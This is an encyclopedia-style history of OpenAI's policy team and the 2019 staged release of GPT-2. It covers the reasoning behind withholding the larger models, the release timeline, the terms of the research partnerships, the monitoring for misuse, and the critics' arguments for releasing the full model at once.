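# OpenAI's policy research team and the staged release of GPT-2

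## The policy team, the model and the release dates

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI trained it in four sizes. When OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019, it published only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released the other three in order of size over the next nine months, ending with the full model in November, and called this procedure staged release.

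OpenAI's policy team, a small group of employees, helped plan the staged release of GPT-2 and studied its effects. The team later worked on cooperation between competing developers, safety claims that outsiders can check, testimony to the US Congress, and reviewing what customers built with GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. The staged release divided AI researchers. Some were glad that a developer had thought about misuse before publishing. Others thought OpenAI was obstructing research over a minor danger or wanted publicity.

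### OpenAI and its Charter

OpenAI was founded in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and was still one in 2018. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its best-known projects in 2018 had little to do with language. They included a system that played the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand that could turn objects over in its fingers.

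OpenAI published most of its research, but Greg Brockman, one of its founders, wrote in January 2016 that the mission was the only fixed goal and everything else was a tactic. For the time being, he wrote, the best tactic was to be quite open.

In April 2018 OpenAI published the Charter, a short statement of principles. The Charter commits OpenAI to using its influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to doing the research that would make AGI safe. If a careful, like-minded project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also commits to staying at the front of AI research, arguing that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

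At the end of its charter, under the heading of cooperation, OpenAI says that it currently publishes most of its research but expects that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while research on safety, policy and standards will become more important to share. The passage is a forecast and sets no threshold for withholding research, lists no sensitive subjects and gives no procedure for deciding. Ten months later, OpenAI quoted it in the GPT-2 announcement and described the decision to withhold the model as possibly the beginning of those concerns.

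OpenAI has since restructured its business. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the company's mission statement in nine years of tax filings, and the last change removed every reference to safety. OpenAI also issued new principles in 2026. Index.vn found that they mention AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter.

### The *Malicious Use* report

The thinking behind the publishing clause is clearer in a longer document from two months earlier, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). Twenty-six researchers from universities, think tanks, security firms and OpenAI published this report in February 2018 on how people might use AI to do deliberate harm. It drew on a workshop held in Oxford a year before that brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The first author, Miles Brundage,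 was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Three of the others worked at OpenAI: Jack Clark (third in an author list ordered by contribution), Michael Page and Dario Amodei.

They considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and only intentional harm. They left out accidents, unemployment and races between developers.

Brundage and colleagues' central point is that AI is dual-use, meaning that the same system can serve good and bad ends. Much of their argument concerns cost. In spear phishing, for example, a criminal writes a deceptive message tailored to one victim. Tailoring takes human labour, so an attacker has to choose between a few convincing messages and many crude ones. A program that tailors messages removes that choice, so more people can afford the attack and direct it at more victims. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make existing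 attacks cheaper in this way, to create some new ones, and to make attacks in general better targeted and harder to trace. They gave examples in digital security, physical security (drones, for instance) and political security, which covers surveillance and propaganda. They discussed machine-made text only briefly, noting that synthetic images, text and audio could be used to impersonate people online or to sway public opinion through social media. OpenAI gave a similar list of dangers for GPT-2 a year later.

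The report makes four recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on malicious uses, and should avoid measures that hold up research unless these bring a matching benefit.
2. AI researchers and engineers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously. They should let possible misuse influence their priorities and norms, and should alert the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful application.
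3. The field should import good practices from areas with longer experience of such problems, computer security in particular. The example that workshop participants favoured was red teaming, in which experts attack their own organisation's systems to find the weaknesses.
4. The discussion should take in more kinds of people, among them civil society groups, businesses, ethicists, national security experts and the general public.

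The first two address a concern from the workshop. Policymakers who don't understand the technology may write bad rules, while researchers who fear for their field's reputation and funding may avoid the subject, and each problem makes the other worse.

Brundage and colleagues treated what a laboratory should do with a finished model separately from their four recommendations, as one of their priorities for further research. They asked whether researchers might sometimes withhold or delay a result. Computer security offered a precedent in responsible disclosure, in which people who find a flaw in an important system commonly tell its developers before the public. The mechanisms the report listed for study included assessing the risks of a result before publishing it, sharing the result only with organisations that meet certain criteria, and letting customers use a capability through a central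 service without giving them the system itself. In 2018 these were still open questions, and the report endorsed no specific scheme. OpenAI later tried all three, the first two with GPT-2 in 2019 and the third with GPT-3 in 2020.

Brundage and colleagues also warned that concerns about misuse should not become an excuse for secrecy when the real motive is competitive advantage, and said that anyone who restricts publication should give the reasons in public. Critics could have quoted this to OpenAI in 2019.

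On 18 April 2018, Clark took the argument to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) explains why he put his hopes in professional norms. Traditional controls did not seem to him to apply to AI, because its capabilities take the form of software, which spreads easily, runs on ordinary hardware and has developers all over the world. But developers could change their habits, and he said they should "think twice before releasing something that can be trivially repurposed for negative uses". He also asked for more funded doctoral places and a government effort to measure AI progress, and attached the new Charter as an example of a public commitment that other companies might copy.

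### Who was on the policy team

Clark joined OpenAI from journalism in 2016. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University where he was later a fellow, he had covered distributed computer systems for *The Register* and neural networks for Bloomberg. He also wrote a weekly newsletter on AI research. At the time of the 2018 hearing, his title was still strategy and communications director, and policy was part of his job. When the *Malicious Use* report came out, OpenAI wrote that it had spent two years on its internal policies, would now engage a wider audience, and wanted to work with more researchers who could contribute to both policy debates and technical research.

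In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (October 2024), Brundage writes that he worked at the US Department of Energy, earned a doctorate at Arizona State University in the human and social dimensions of science and technology, and held a postdoctoral post at Oxford. He joined OpenAI in 2018 as a research scientist on the policy team and later became head of policy research. Amanda Askell, a philosopher, followed as a research scientist in ethics and policy. Her profile page at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Amanda Askell*, lists responsible AI development and cooperation among her subjects. By the end of 2019 the team also included Irene Solaiman and Gretchen Krueger.

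By February 2019 Clark's title was policy director. On the day of the GPT-2 announcement he, Askell and Brundage recorded a long interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope* shows roughly how they divided the work. Brundage and Askell mostly did research and occasionally visited policymakers. Clark spent perhaps half his time visiting them and called himself a translator. In his experience, technology companies usually sent someone who knew politics but not the technology, so neither side learned much. He preferred to tell officials what a technique could do now and where it might go in four or five years.

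Clark later said that the team looked for people with an "idiosyncratic specialism" and evidence of technical interest and intuition. Members' specialisms included the long-term ethics of advanced AI, the geopolitics of computing hardware, the red-teaming of technical systems and the way that models represent different groups of people. The team welcomed candidates with doctorates, as well as those with no degree but a verifiable record in industry. Candidates had to be familiar with the technology because policy staff worked inside technical teams on particular projects, such as GPT-2.

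The author lists from 2019 fit that account. Six technical researchers, none of them from the policy team, signed the paper on the model, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). Clark and Brundage co-signed the public announcement. Brundage is listed first on the May update, which Askell also signed. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full account of the release, came out in August and was revised in November. It lists its authors by contribution, and the first four are Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and Askell. Author order is a rough guide to who did what, but it looks as though the technical researchers built the model and the policy team took over more and more of the work on its release.

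### What GPT-2 is and what it could do

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The suggestions above a phone's keyboard are a familiar case, and *Alice in Passphraseland* (2021), a study of passphrases that made use of GPT-2, explains the idea that way. To generate text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. (Strictly speaking GPT-2 works with fragments of words, but nothing here depends on that.) The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its words, each given all the words before it:

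$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

If the program always picks the most likely word, its output becomes predictable and repetitive, but drawing from the whole vocabulary will eventually produce an absurd choice. A common compromise is to draw only from a limited number of the most likely words, such as the top forty. Solaiman and colleagues note that a higher limit gives more varied text.

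Training adjusts a long list of numbers, the model's parameters, so that the model assigns higher probabilities to the words that people actually wrote. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. Both are transformers, a type of neural network that can draw directly on all the previous words when predicting the next one.

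A model's weights are the file that holds its trained parameters. The weights of the largest GPT-2 take up about six gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, which fits on a memory stick. Training a model is expensive, but copying the file costs next to nothing, as Brundage pointed out in the interview on the day of the announcement. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its maker's knowledge, and the maker can't take the weights back. In the GPT-2 debate, to "release" a version means to publish its weights.

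Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts so that it writes in a certain way. OpenAI's announcement of 14 February, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), gives the example of a model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. A user could specify a product category and a star rating and get a matching review. This is a small example of the dual-use problem, since the same model can write fake reviews.

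OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of about eight million web pages containing 40 gigabytes of text. To get pages of reasonable quality without reading them, it used only links posted on the discussion site Reddit that had at least three "karma", the site's measure of other users' approval. It also removed documents that were less than half English. Google, Archive.org, Blogspot, GitHub and the *New York Times* were among the most frequent sources.

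Earlier models had mostly learned from one kind of text, such as novels or news. Because WebText was more varied, GPT-2 could attempt tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for, and this interested researchers more than its writing did. In the clearest case, GPT-2 learned some basic French translation, although French made up only 0.025% of WebText. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that ordinary web pages sometimes contain a French phrase next to its English meaning, and a model that has picked up the connection predicts such pages better.

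OpenAI tested this by giving the model standard tests without any training on them. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, it got 63.24% right, against a previous record of 59.23% and more than 95% for people. Perplexity on the same test fell from 99 to 8.6. Perplexity is computed as

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

and a value of 8.6 means that the model was about as uncertain as someone guessing among eight or nine equally likely words. (OpenAI put people at between one and two.) On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, the model reached 70.70%, where the record had been 63.7% and people score above 92%. And on CoQA, a test of questions about a given document, Radford and colleagues report a score of 55, level with or better than three of four baseline systems, without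 using the test's 127,000 or so training examples. Elsewhere it did less well. OpenAI said plainly that its results in question answering, summarisation and translation were far behind those of specialised systems.

GPT-2's writing samples raised the question of misuse. The model continues the text a user gives it in the same style, in the best cases for a page or more. It is not a chatbot and does not reliably follow instructions, so a user who wants a news story writes the opening. OpenAI estimated that the full model produced a reasonable sample about half the time on subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*. It could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. Typical failures were repetition, abrupt changes of topic, and mistakes about how the world works, such as fires burning under water.

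OpenAI did not explain what counted as reasonable when it gave the figure of one half, or who had judged it. It also said it had chosen its published samples by hand, though it thought them not too unrepresentative. The figure is best read as the developers' impression after a lot of use. But even a much lower rate would have been useful to someone who wanted fake text, because the model is fast and a person can discard the bad samples.

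### The four releases

Solaiman and colleagues give the timeline by month. The exact August date comes from the encyclopedia article *GPT-2*, and the November date from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

| Date (2019) | Version released | Size as first stated | Published at the same time | Versions still withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
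| 14 February | 124M | 117M | Technical paper; code for generating samples | 355M, 774M, 1.5B |
| May | 355M | 345M | Sample texts from all four versions; a simple program for detecting them; part of WebText | 774M, 1.5B |
| 20 August | 774M | 762M | First version of the report on the release; a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models | 1.5B |
| 5 November | 1.5B | 1.5B | A stronger detection program; the revised report | None |

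The May release nearly tripled the size of the version that the public could use, and each later release roughly doubled it. In February OpenAI also withheld the training code and all of WebText. In May it released about 250,000 sample texts for each combination of model and sampling method, which let outside researchers study the output of the larger versions before they could run them. That month it also began sharing the two largest versions with selected researchers.

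In August, OpenAI wrote that it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M version could change the plan. By November, other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI still released the full model, partly to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

The table includes a column of first-stated sizes because the early figures still cause confusion. OpenAI states on the model's download page, *gpt-2*, that the original parameter counts were wrong "due to an error". The August announcement used the corrected numbers, including 1,558 million for the full version, but the February post kept the old ones, as did many papers. *Alice in Passphraseland*, written more than two years after the first release, still lists the 124M, 355M and 774M models as 117M, 345M and 762M.

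## OpenAI's case for staged release and how it was carried out

OpenAI never set out its case for withholding GPT-2 in one place. It gave its reasons in the announcement of 14 February 2019, in the policy team's interview with 80,000 Hours on the same day, and in updates over the next nine months. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A program that writes fluent text makes disinformation, impersonation and spam cheaper, and more people will do these things if they cost less.
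2. The method that produced GPT-2 will produce stronger models, so the problem will grow.
3. A developer that holds a model back limits who has it at first, and gives everyone else time to prepare.
4. AI researchers will need to be good at deciding what to publish, and they should practise while mistakes are still cheap.

### Cheaper text

OpenAI named four malicious uses in its announcement: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing messages. It also listed four beneficial uses, which were writing assistants, better chatbots, translation and speech recognition.

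People were already doing all four harmful things without AI, and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pressed the team on this. He said phishing was already so easy that it was almost funny, and asked how much AI would add. Clark, like the *Malicious Use* report, focused on cost. If phishing or disinformation became a hundred times cheaper, he said, different people would take it up. He compared this with drones. Sniper rifles had long let people attack from a distance, but drones were cheaper and quicker to get, and once armed groups had them, armies had to equip their soldiers differently. Askell suggested asking what currently holds people back. Often, she said, it is only the effort involved, and a little extra effort puts many people off. Without that effort, there could be far more misuse, perhaps more than existing laws and institutions can handle.

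On this view the quality of GPT-2's writing matters less than its speed and volume, which Brundage also stressed. Clark's most striking example needs hardly any quality at all: to stop two people from having a conversation in public, he said, he would only have to be incoherent and never stop talking. (A much cruder program than GPT-2 could do that, so the example is better support for the general worry than for withholding this model.)

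The hundredfold saving was an illustration. OpenAI had not measured how much labour GPT-2 would save a propagandist, and Brundage admitted that the team had little solid information about how people were using weaker text generators.

OpenAI also could not remove GPT-2's harmful abilities and publish the rest. The model's skill came from the variety of its training text, and Brundage said that nobody yet knew how to train a language model that was competent in a narrow area and useless for anything bad. OpenAI's main means of control was therefore its decision about release.

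### Stronger successors

GPT-2 was a larger version of GPT, trained on more than ten times as much text, and OpenAI expected further gains from more data and computing power. In the interview, Clark said that the computing power used for the largest AI results had grown about 300,000-fold in six years. He said that people are bad at imagining such growth, and he doubted that anyone could predict much beyond the next three years.

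This forecast was sound. GPT-3, which OpenAI built in much the same way on a larger scale, followed in 2020. The forecast matters to the case for staged release because a developer that starts thinking about release only once a model is unmistakably dangerous may have very little time to do so.

### Buying time

OpenAI acknowledged in February that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and publish their version. It claimed only that withholding the weights would initially limit how many organisations could do this and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. Solaiman and colleagues later added that researchers could use the time to work on defences, and the public could get used to trusting what it read a little less.

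The best argument for waiting is that a developer can't recall a harmful model after publishing it, but can still publish a harmless one later. So a developer that is unsure whether its model is harmful has some reason to wait, at least until somebody else publishes an equivalent.

OpenAI also urged governments to use the time to monitor the spread and social effects of AI more systematically and, as Clark had asked Congress to do in 2018, to measure its progress. This would give both laboratories and officials better evidence for decisions like this one. Willison (2024) reports in *GPT-2 five years later* that Clark still stood by that recommendation.

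OpenAI published the paper describing the techniques behind GPT-2 and did not propose restricting research in general. It wrote that the techniques were so basic to the field that nobody could control them without slowing AI as a whole. Askell told 80,000 Hours that a blanket rule against releasing models would probably do harm. She wanted developers to decide case by case.

### Practising early

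Clark described the language work as an experiment in an area where the effects could be severe but lives were not at risk. He expected much harder questions about publication soon, for instance when armed drones become autonomous. He would count it as a good result if the whole field discussed GPT-2 and concluded that OpenAI had been "ever so slightly too extreme in this instance", because everyone would then know better what counted as too extreme. He also hoped that other developers would try their own release experiments once OpenAI had taken the risk of going first.

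He made the same point six months later in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He said that if researchers ever succeed in building AGI, they will need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody has to create those examples where none exist.

To set a useful example, OpenAI had to announce what it was withholding and why. Brundage said that laboratories had held back models and code before, but he thought OpenAI was new in doing so explicitly because of misuse and in saying so publicly to start a debate. According to Clark, researchers who worked with very large models sometimes admitted in private that they found them unsettling, but kept quiet in public because they didn't want to look alarmist, scare off funding or break their employers' rules on communication. He compared OpenAI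 to a lawn mower company that opens its press campaign by announcing that the mower leaks a little oil. Askell hoped the debate would make room for positions between publishing everything and publishing nothing. She said she valued openness because it lets others repeat experiments, brings new people into the field and moves the science forward.

Someone who thought GPT-2 was harmless could still support withholding it for this reason, as a rehearsal. But if almost any discussion afterwards counts as a success, including one that concludes OpenAI overreacted, it is difficult to say what outcome would have shown the decision to be wrong.

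### How the decision came about

OpenAI called both the decision and its public explanation an experiment, and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It was more confident that AI researchers would eventually need to consider publication norms carefully in some areas. Askell said in the interview that there was no template to follow and that it would be easy to make a slightly wrong call. Clark had consulted people in several governments beforehand, letting them try the model without revealing how it worked. He thought this had given the team a better idea of the threat, but said they might still have got it horribly wrong.

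Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, is based on interviews with AI researchers. Its account of events inside OpenAI relies mainly on a senior member of the company whom Shevlane calls Cameron. Cameron recalled that during 2018 staff played with early versions of GPT-2 and began to ask whether they had built "deep fakes for text". Some people advised against releasing anything before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron was using the model in an airport to generate fake news about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was startled by how good it had become. His colleagues grew more worried when he posted samples, noting which had come out on the first attempt so that nobody would suspect him of picking the best.

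Cameron said that OpenAI withheld the model partly because of possible misuse and partly as "a symbolic thing". He said that if the field did not start changing its publication norms while the idea still looked like a joke, it would not be ready when the norms became important, in about five years. A second member of the policy team also told Shevlane that the decision was somewhat symbolic.

Google gave OpenAI another reason to act in January 2019, when its researchers published a post about a related model, Transformer-XL, and listed generating realistic long articles among the model's exciting possible applications. Cameron and his colleagues concluded that others would soon be discussing the same capability without mentioning misuse, and they wanted to frame the subject first. The closer Google was to a similar model, the less time OpenAI could hope to gain by withholding GPT-2, but the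 more urgent it became to set an example.

These recollections came a year or more later, from people with an interest in how the story is told. But they match what Clark said on the day of the announcement about wanting to provoke a debate, so the symbolic motive was probably part of the decision from the start.

### From a partial release to a staged one

To reproduce a model like GPT-2, a researcher needs code to train it, text to train it on and enough computing power. OpenAI had withheld its training code and text along with the larger models' weights, but it described the model's design and how it had collected the text. Withholding the code and text could slow down a competent team but would not stop it from reproducing the model.

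OpenAI released the 124M version under a standard open-source licence, with an added request to use GPT-2 responsibly and clearly indicate which content it had generated. Shevlane doubts that this wording created a legal obligation and knows of no attempt to enforce it. An OpenAI staff member told him that OpenAI had considered using licences against misuse, but that they would be unenforceable in much of the world, for instance against authoritarian governments.

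In February 2019 OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and did not say that it would ever release the larger versions. The term "staged release" first appears in its May update, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. Solaiman and colleagues, writing in November, present staged release as the choice from the start. The February wording doesn't rule that out, but an outsider could reasonably have concluded from it that OpenAI meant to keep the full model private indefinitely.

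With the May update OpenAI also published the factors it had considered before releasing the 355M version:

- how easily different kinds of user could get coherent text out of each size of model
- how much of the work a human still had to do
- how likely other developers were to replicate and publish the model, and how soon
- evidence of how people were using it, together with experts' inferences about uses that nobody could observe
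- demonstrations of what it could do, such as the generator of fake product reviews
- how much people wanted the model for good purposes
- the opinions of experts and others with a stake in the decision

OpenAI did not say how it weighed these factors against one another or what result would have stopped the release, and it admitted it was uncertain about some of them. But it explained how replication had influenced its decision. It judged the 355M version riskier than the 124M and much less risky than the full model, and it thought that many others could already train a model as good as the 355M, in which case withholding it would prevent little harm.

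The drawback of a release policy built on this factor is that it depends on what competitors can do as well as on how dangerous the model is, so a harmful model becomes acceptable to publish once enough other people have one. Something like this seems to have happened with the last step, the release of the full version in November. Cameron told Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to that decision.

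The later releases also show how weak the connection was between the evidence and OpenAI's decisions. In August, OpenAI wrote that research on how convincing people found machine-written news had made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it released the 774M model in the same announcement. In November, it said that readers had found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the 774M model's, and that this made it more inclined to release the full model. Each statement is reasonable on its own, but OpenAI had not said in advance what findings would delay a release, so outsiders could not tell whether the studies affected the schedule.

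OpenAI published the full model with a model card, a short document on the model's known flaws and biases. It released a detection program at the same time, and recognised that anyone producing fake text could use the program to practise evading it.

### Access for chosen researchers

Outsiders could not study the dangers of the larger versions without some access to them. OpenAI's answer, which it announced in May, was partnership-based sharing. By August it had four partners:

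| Partner | Subject of study |
|---|---|
| Cornell University | How easily machine-written disinformation takes people in |
| Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism | How terrorists and extremists could misuse GPT-2 |
| University of Oregon | Biases in what GPT-2 writes |
| University of Texas at Austin | Whether statistical methods can detect GPT-2's text, particularly after fine-tuning |

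Some partners received the model under a legal agreement, and others received access to a secure interface for generating text. An interface is safer for the developer because the weights never leave the developer's computers. But a researcher who can only generate text can't fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning was central to the work at Middlebury and Texas.

According to Solaiman and colleagues' summary of the agreement, the partner paid nothing and could use the model only for internal research on language processing, for purposes listed in an annex written for that partner. It could not pass the model on, use it commercially or publish anything derived from it without permission. It had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and deliver a written account at the end of the evaluation period, when the agreement expired. Either side could leave earlier with thirty days' notice. The agreement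 tightly limited OpenAI's liability and left the partner's unlimited.

The most delicate terms concerned publication. A partner had to send OpenAI its manuscript thirty days before submitting it anywhere and could not publish without written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. But OpenAI, whose model was under study, also decided what counted as a safety ground, and the summary mentions no appeal. There is no sign that OpenAI used this power to suppress unfavourable findings. It publicised one such finding, from Middlebury, that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda.

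Partnerships reached only a few people. Shevlane notes that some of the partners were social scientists, and that most AI researchers had to wait for the public releases. He writes that OpenAI chose to keep the model from spreading when this conflicted with wider access for researchers.

Everyone else could use the sample texts OpenAI had published in May, for instance to compare how detectable or biased the output was at different model sizes. Because the collection was fixed, it was of little use to spammers, who need new messages on chosen subjects, but it also didn't help researchers who wanted to try their own prompts.

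### Watching for misuse

OpenAI released a small model first to learn from what people did with it. It therefore monitored websites and anonymous forums whose users had a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It also consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence.

Solaiman and colleagues sorted the people they worried might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier was unskilled people motivated by ideology or just curiosity, like the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages in 2016. The middle tier was people who could program well enough to build a tool for spamming websites. The highest tier was advanced persistent threats, the security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for a state.

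Forum monitoring works fairly well for the two lower groups, who often discuss their plans in public. OpenAI found some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but little sign that anyone was acting on it. It attributed the discussion to press coverage of its own announcement, which suggests that a public warning can also draw attention to what it warns about.

Solaiman and colleagues thought state-backed groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and wrote that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting them. It relied on outside partners and specialists instead. Because state-backed groups don't plan on open forums, OpenAI could infer very little about governments from the silence it observed, though it could learn something about amateurs and small-time spammers.

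That weakens the case for staged release less than it may seem. The main worry about cheap text was that it would let people produce propaganda or spam who could not afford to before, and a well-funded state could already train its own model. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staged release would mostly affect people with low or middling resources. A more serious limitation is that OpenAI judged larger models by experience with smaller ones. If people ignored the 124M version because it wrote badly, their lack of interest was poor evidence of what they would do with a model that wrote well.

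### The difficulties OpenAI admitted

By November OpenAI had identified problems with its own procedure. It had found it difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication, and Solaiman and colleagues called for a more principled way to do so. They also said it was unclear how to compare the potential for misuse of two models with different strengths, especially when fine-tuning was involved.

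Partnerships were slow to arrange because each agreement took detailed negotiation. OpenAI published a template, but Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no standard approach would fit every case. They suggested vetting researchers once and letting them use several models on the same terms, much as geneticists do with sensitive data. But every additional partner made it more likely that someone would leak the model or that hackers would steal it, so quicker and wider access would have increased the risk OpenAI was trying to contain.

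Private sharing could also be unfair. A rich laboratory that is refused access can train its own version of the model, while a researcher without much computing power has to wait. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that sharing arrangements should not put such researchers at an excessive disadvantage and that commercial developers should avoid conflicts of interest when choosing partners, but they did not propose a way to ensure either.

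The last problem was that OpenAI knew little about what other developers were doing. Before the February announcement, it did not know whether other laboratories would publish similar models, or how soon. Afterwards, it still largely could not find out how far attempts to replicate GPT-2 had got. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had succeeded, but it described such conversations as difficult because they meant talking candidly about proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to approach. The value of the delay depended on this information. Brundage had said in February that OpenAI might have decided differently if it had known that someone else was about to release a model a hundred times larger.

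## The case for releasing the full model at once

Researchers started objecting on the day of the announcement, mostly on Twitter, and by the end of February several had explained their reasons at length. Askell and Brundage answered some of them in *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019), a live discussion run by the TWIML podcast. Many critics suspected OpenAI of wanting publicity, but they also made arguments that did not depend on its motives.

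### Checking and building on the work

AI researchers often publish a trained model along with the paper about it, so that others can check the results and build on them. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, defended this custom in an open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He did not doubt OpenAI's results, but he wrote that people trusted OpenAI because it had published its earlier work openly, and that if secrecy became normal, nobody could catch the laboratories that lied. He also feared that others would follow OpenAI's example and that researchers would have to keep rebuilding one another's work from scratch.

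The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, pointed out that companies already have commercial reasons to keep data and code to themselves. The custom of openness gives them a social reason to publish anyway, and EFF thought OpenAI was weakening that custom. Google had released its language model BERT in full less than half a year earlier, and much research already depended on it.

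According to VentureBeat, Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, argued on the podcast panel that withholding the model hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who have the least access to resources. She didn't think it would stop anyone malicious either, "because there's already so much available in the open". Askell and Brundage replied that they were not confident people would use the model more for good than for harm, and that OpenAI was considering access for vetted researchers. Such access was at best a partial answer, since OpenAI had only four partner institutions by August.

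Anandkumar and Clark also argued on Twitter. According to Zachary Lipton (2019), on his blog *Approximately Correct*, Anandkumar accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait, and Clark defended the decision by citing impersonation and fake news. Clark wrote in another tweet, which The Next Web reproduced, that OpenAI wanted this conversation to find better approaches. He asked how anyone should assess the risk of "things that need to be tested empirically". Many researchers would have said that testing the model was their job, and they were annoyed that OpenAI had let journalists try the full version first. Matt Gardner, who works on language processing, wrote that "no researchers that I know of got to see the large model."

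A doctoral student at Berkeley, whom Shevlane calls Alexis, agreed that publishing a model lets researchers find out together what it can do. But he said that if they find people can misuse it, it's too late by then.

### Whether GPT-2 was anything special

Lipton thought OpenAI was acting as if it had something other laboratories lacked. He considered GPT-2 good work "straight down the middle of the mainstream NLP research" (NLP is natural language processing), and he expected any of dozens of equally strong groups to produce something similar within a month or two. The danger wasn't new to him either, because in 2015 he had trained a network to write product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. He therefore questioned what OpenAI would achieve by withholding its version.

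A reader called Kaj replied under the post that OpenAI had already answered this by saying it wanted time for discussion. Lipton was not convinced. He wanted a serious public conversation about the risks of machine learning, but thought a press campaign was the wrong way to begin one.

Other researchers made jokes, including Yoav Goldberg and Ben Recht, according to Lipton. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote in a tweet marked as trolling that "every new human can potentially be used to generate fake news" and asked whether people should stop making babies. Shevlane quotes a researcher who joked that GPT-2 was "dangerous now" because it had beaten the previous record on WikiText-103, a test made from Wikipedia articles, by 0.8 points of perplexity.

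LeCun's joke ignores the cost of producing text. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University who had interned at OpenAI in 2017, agreed with OpenAI in *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that cheap text would let more people run large disinformation campaigns. The sarcasm disappointed him because students pick up such attitudes from famous researchers, as he said he had.

The joke about WikiText is fair for that test. GPT-2 scored 17.48 without any training on it, and the previous best model, which had been trained on it, scored 18.3. But Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who replied to Zhang in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), pointed to the far larger gain on LAMBADA, a harder test of whether a model can keep track of a long passage. That ability matters more to someone who wants the model to write a whole article.

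The two sides also disagreed about OpenAI's best-known sample, a news story about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Lowe conceded that OpenAI had only scaled up earlier research, but he was amazed. In late 2016 he had searched the output of his own dialogue models for a single sentence that fitted its context, and now GPT-2 could use the same name for an invented scientist throughout a story. Zhang noticed that the unicorns have one distinctive horn in the first sentence and four in the next, and that an absurd opening helps to hide an absurd continuation. He judged that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for direct misuse. He later added a correction saying that he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples, and that the right ones were much closer to the samples OpenAI had showcased. Zelikman replied that fake news had never needed to be consistent,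 since it only had to roughly repeat the headline.

The critics were right that GPT-2's method was familiar, though its results were new, as Lowe and Zelikman said. But if the model was so ordinary that dozens of groups could publish an equivalent within two months, researchers wouldn't have to do without one for long, which weakens the complaint that withholding the model hurt research.

### The Photoshop comparison

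Zhang had a more general argument for release, based on a distinction between destructive and deceptive technologies. Destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, do physical damage whether or not the victims know about them, so society has to restrict access. Deceptive ones work by influencing people's beliefs and lose most of their power once the public knows what they can do.

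Zhang compared machine-made text to photo editing. Stalin's censors could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that anyone could alter a photograph. Photoshop later gave schoolchildren much better tools, but society was relatively unharmed because everyone knows about Photoshop. Zhang expected people to become sceptical of machine-made text in the same way.

OpenAI could have raised awareness of GPT-2 without publishing the weights, and its announcement had already done a lot of that. Zhang answered that few people read a laboratory's research blog, while open models reach many more through what others build with them. He mentioned a popular website of computer-generated faces and an AI-made portrait that sold at auction for nearly half a million dollars.

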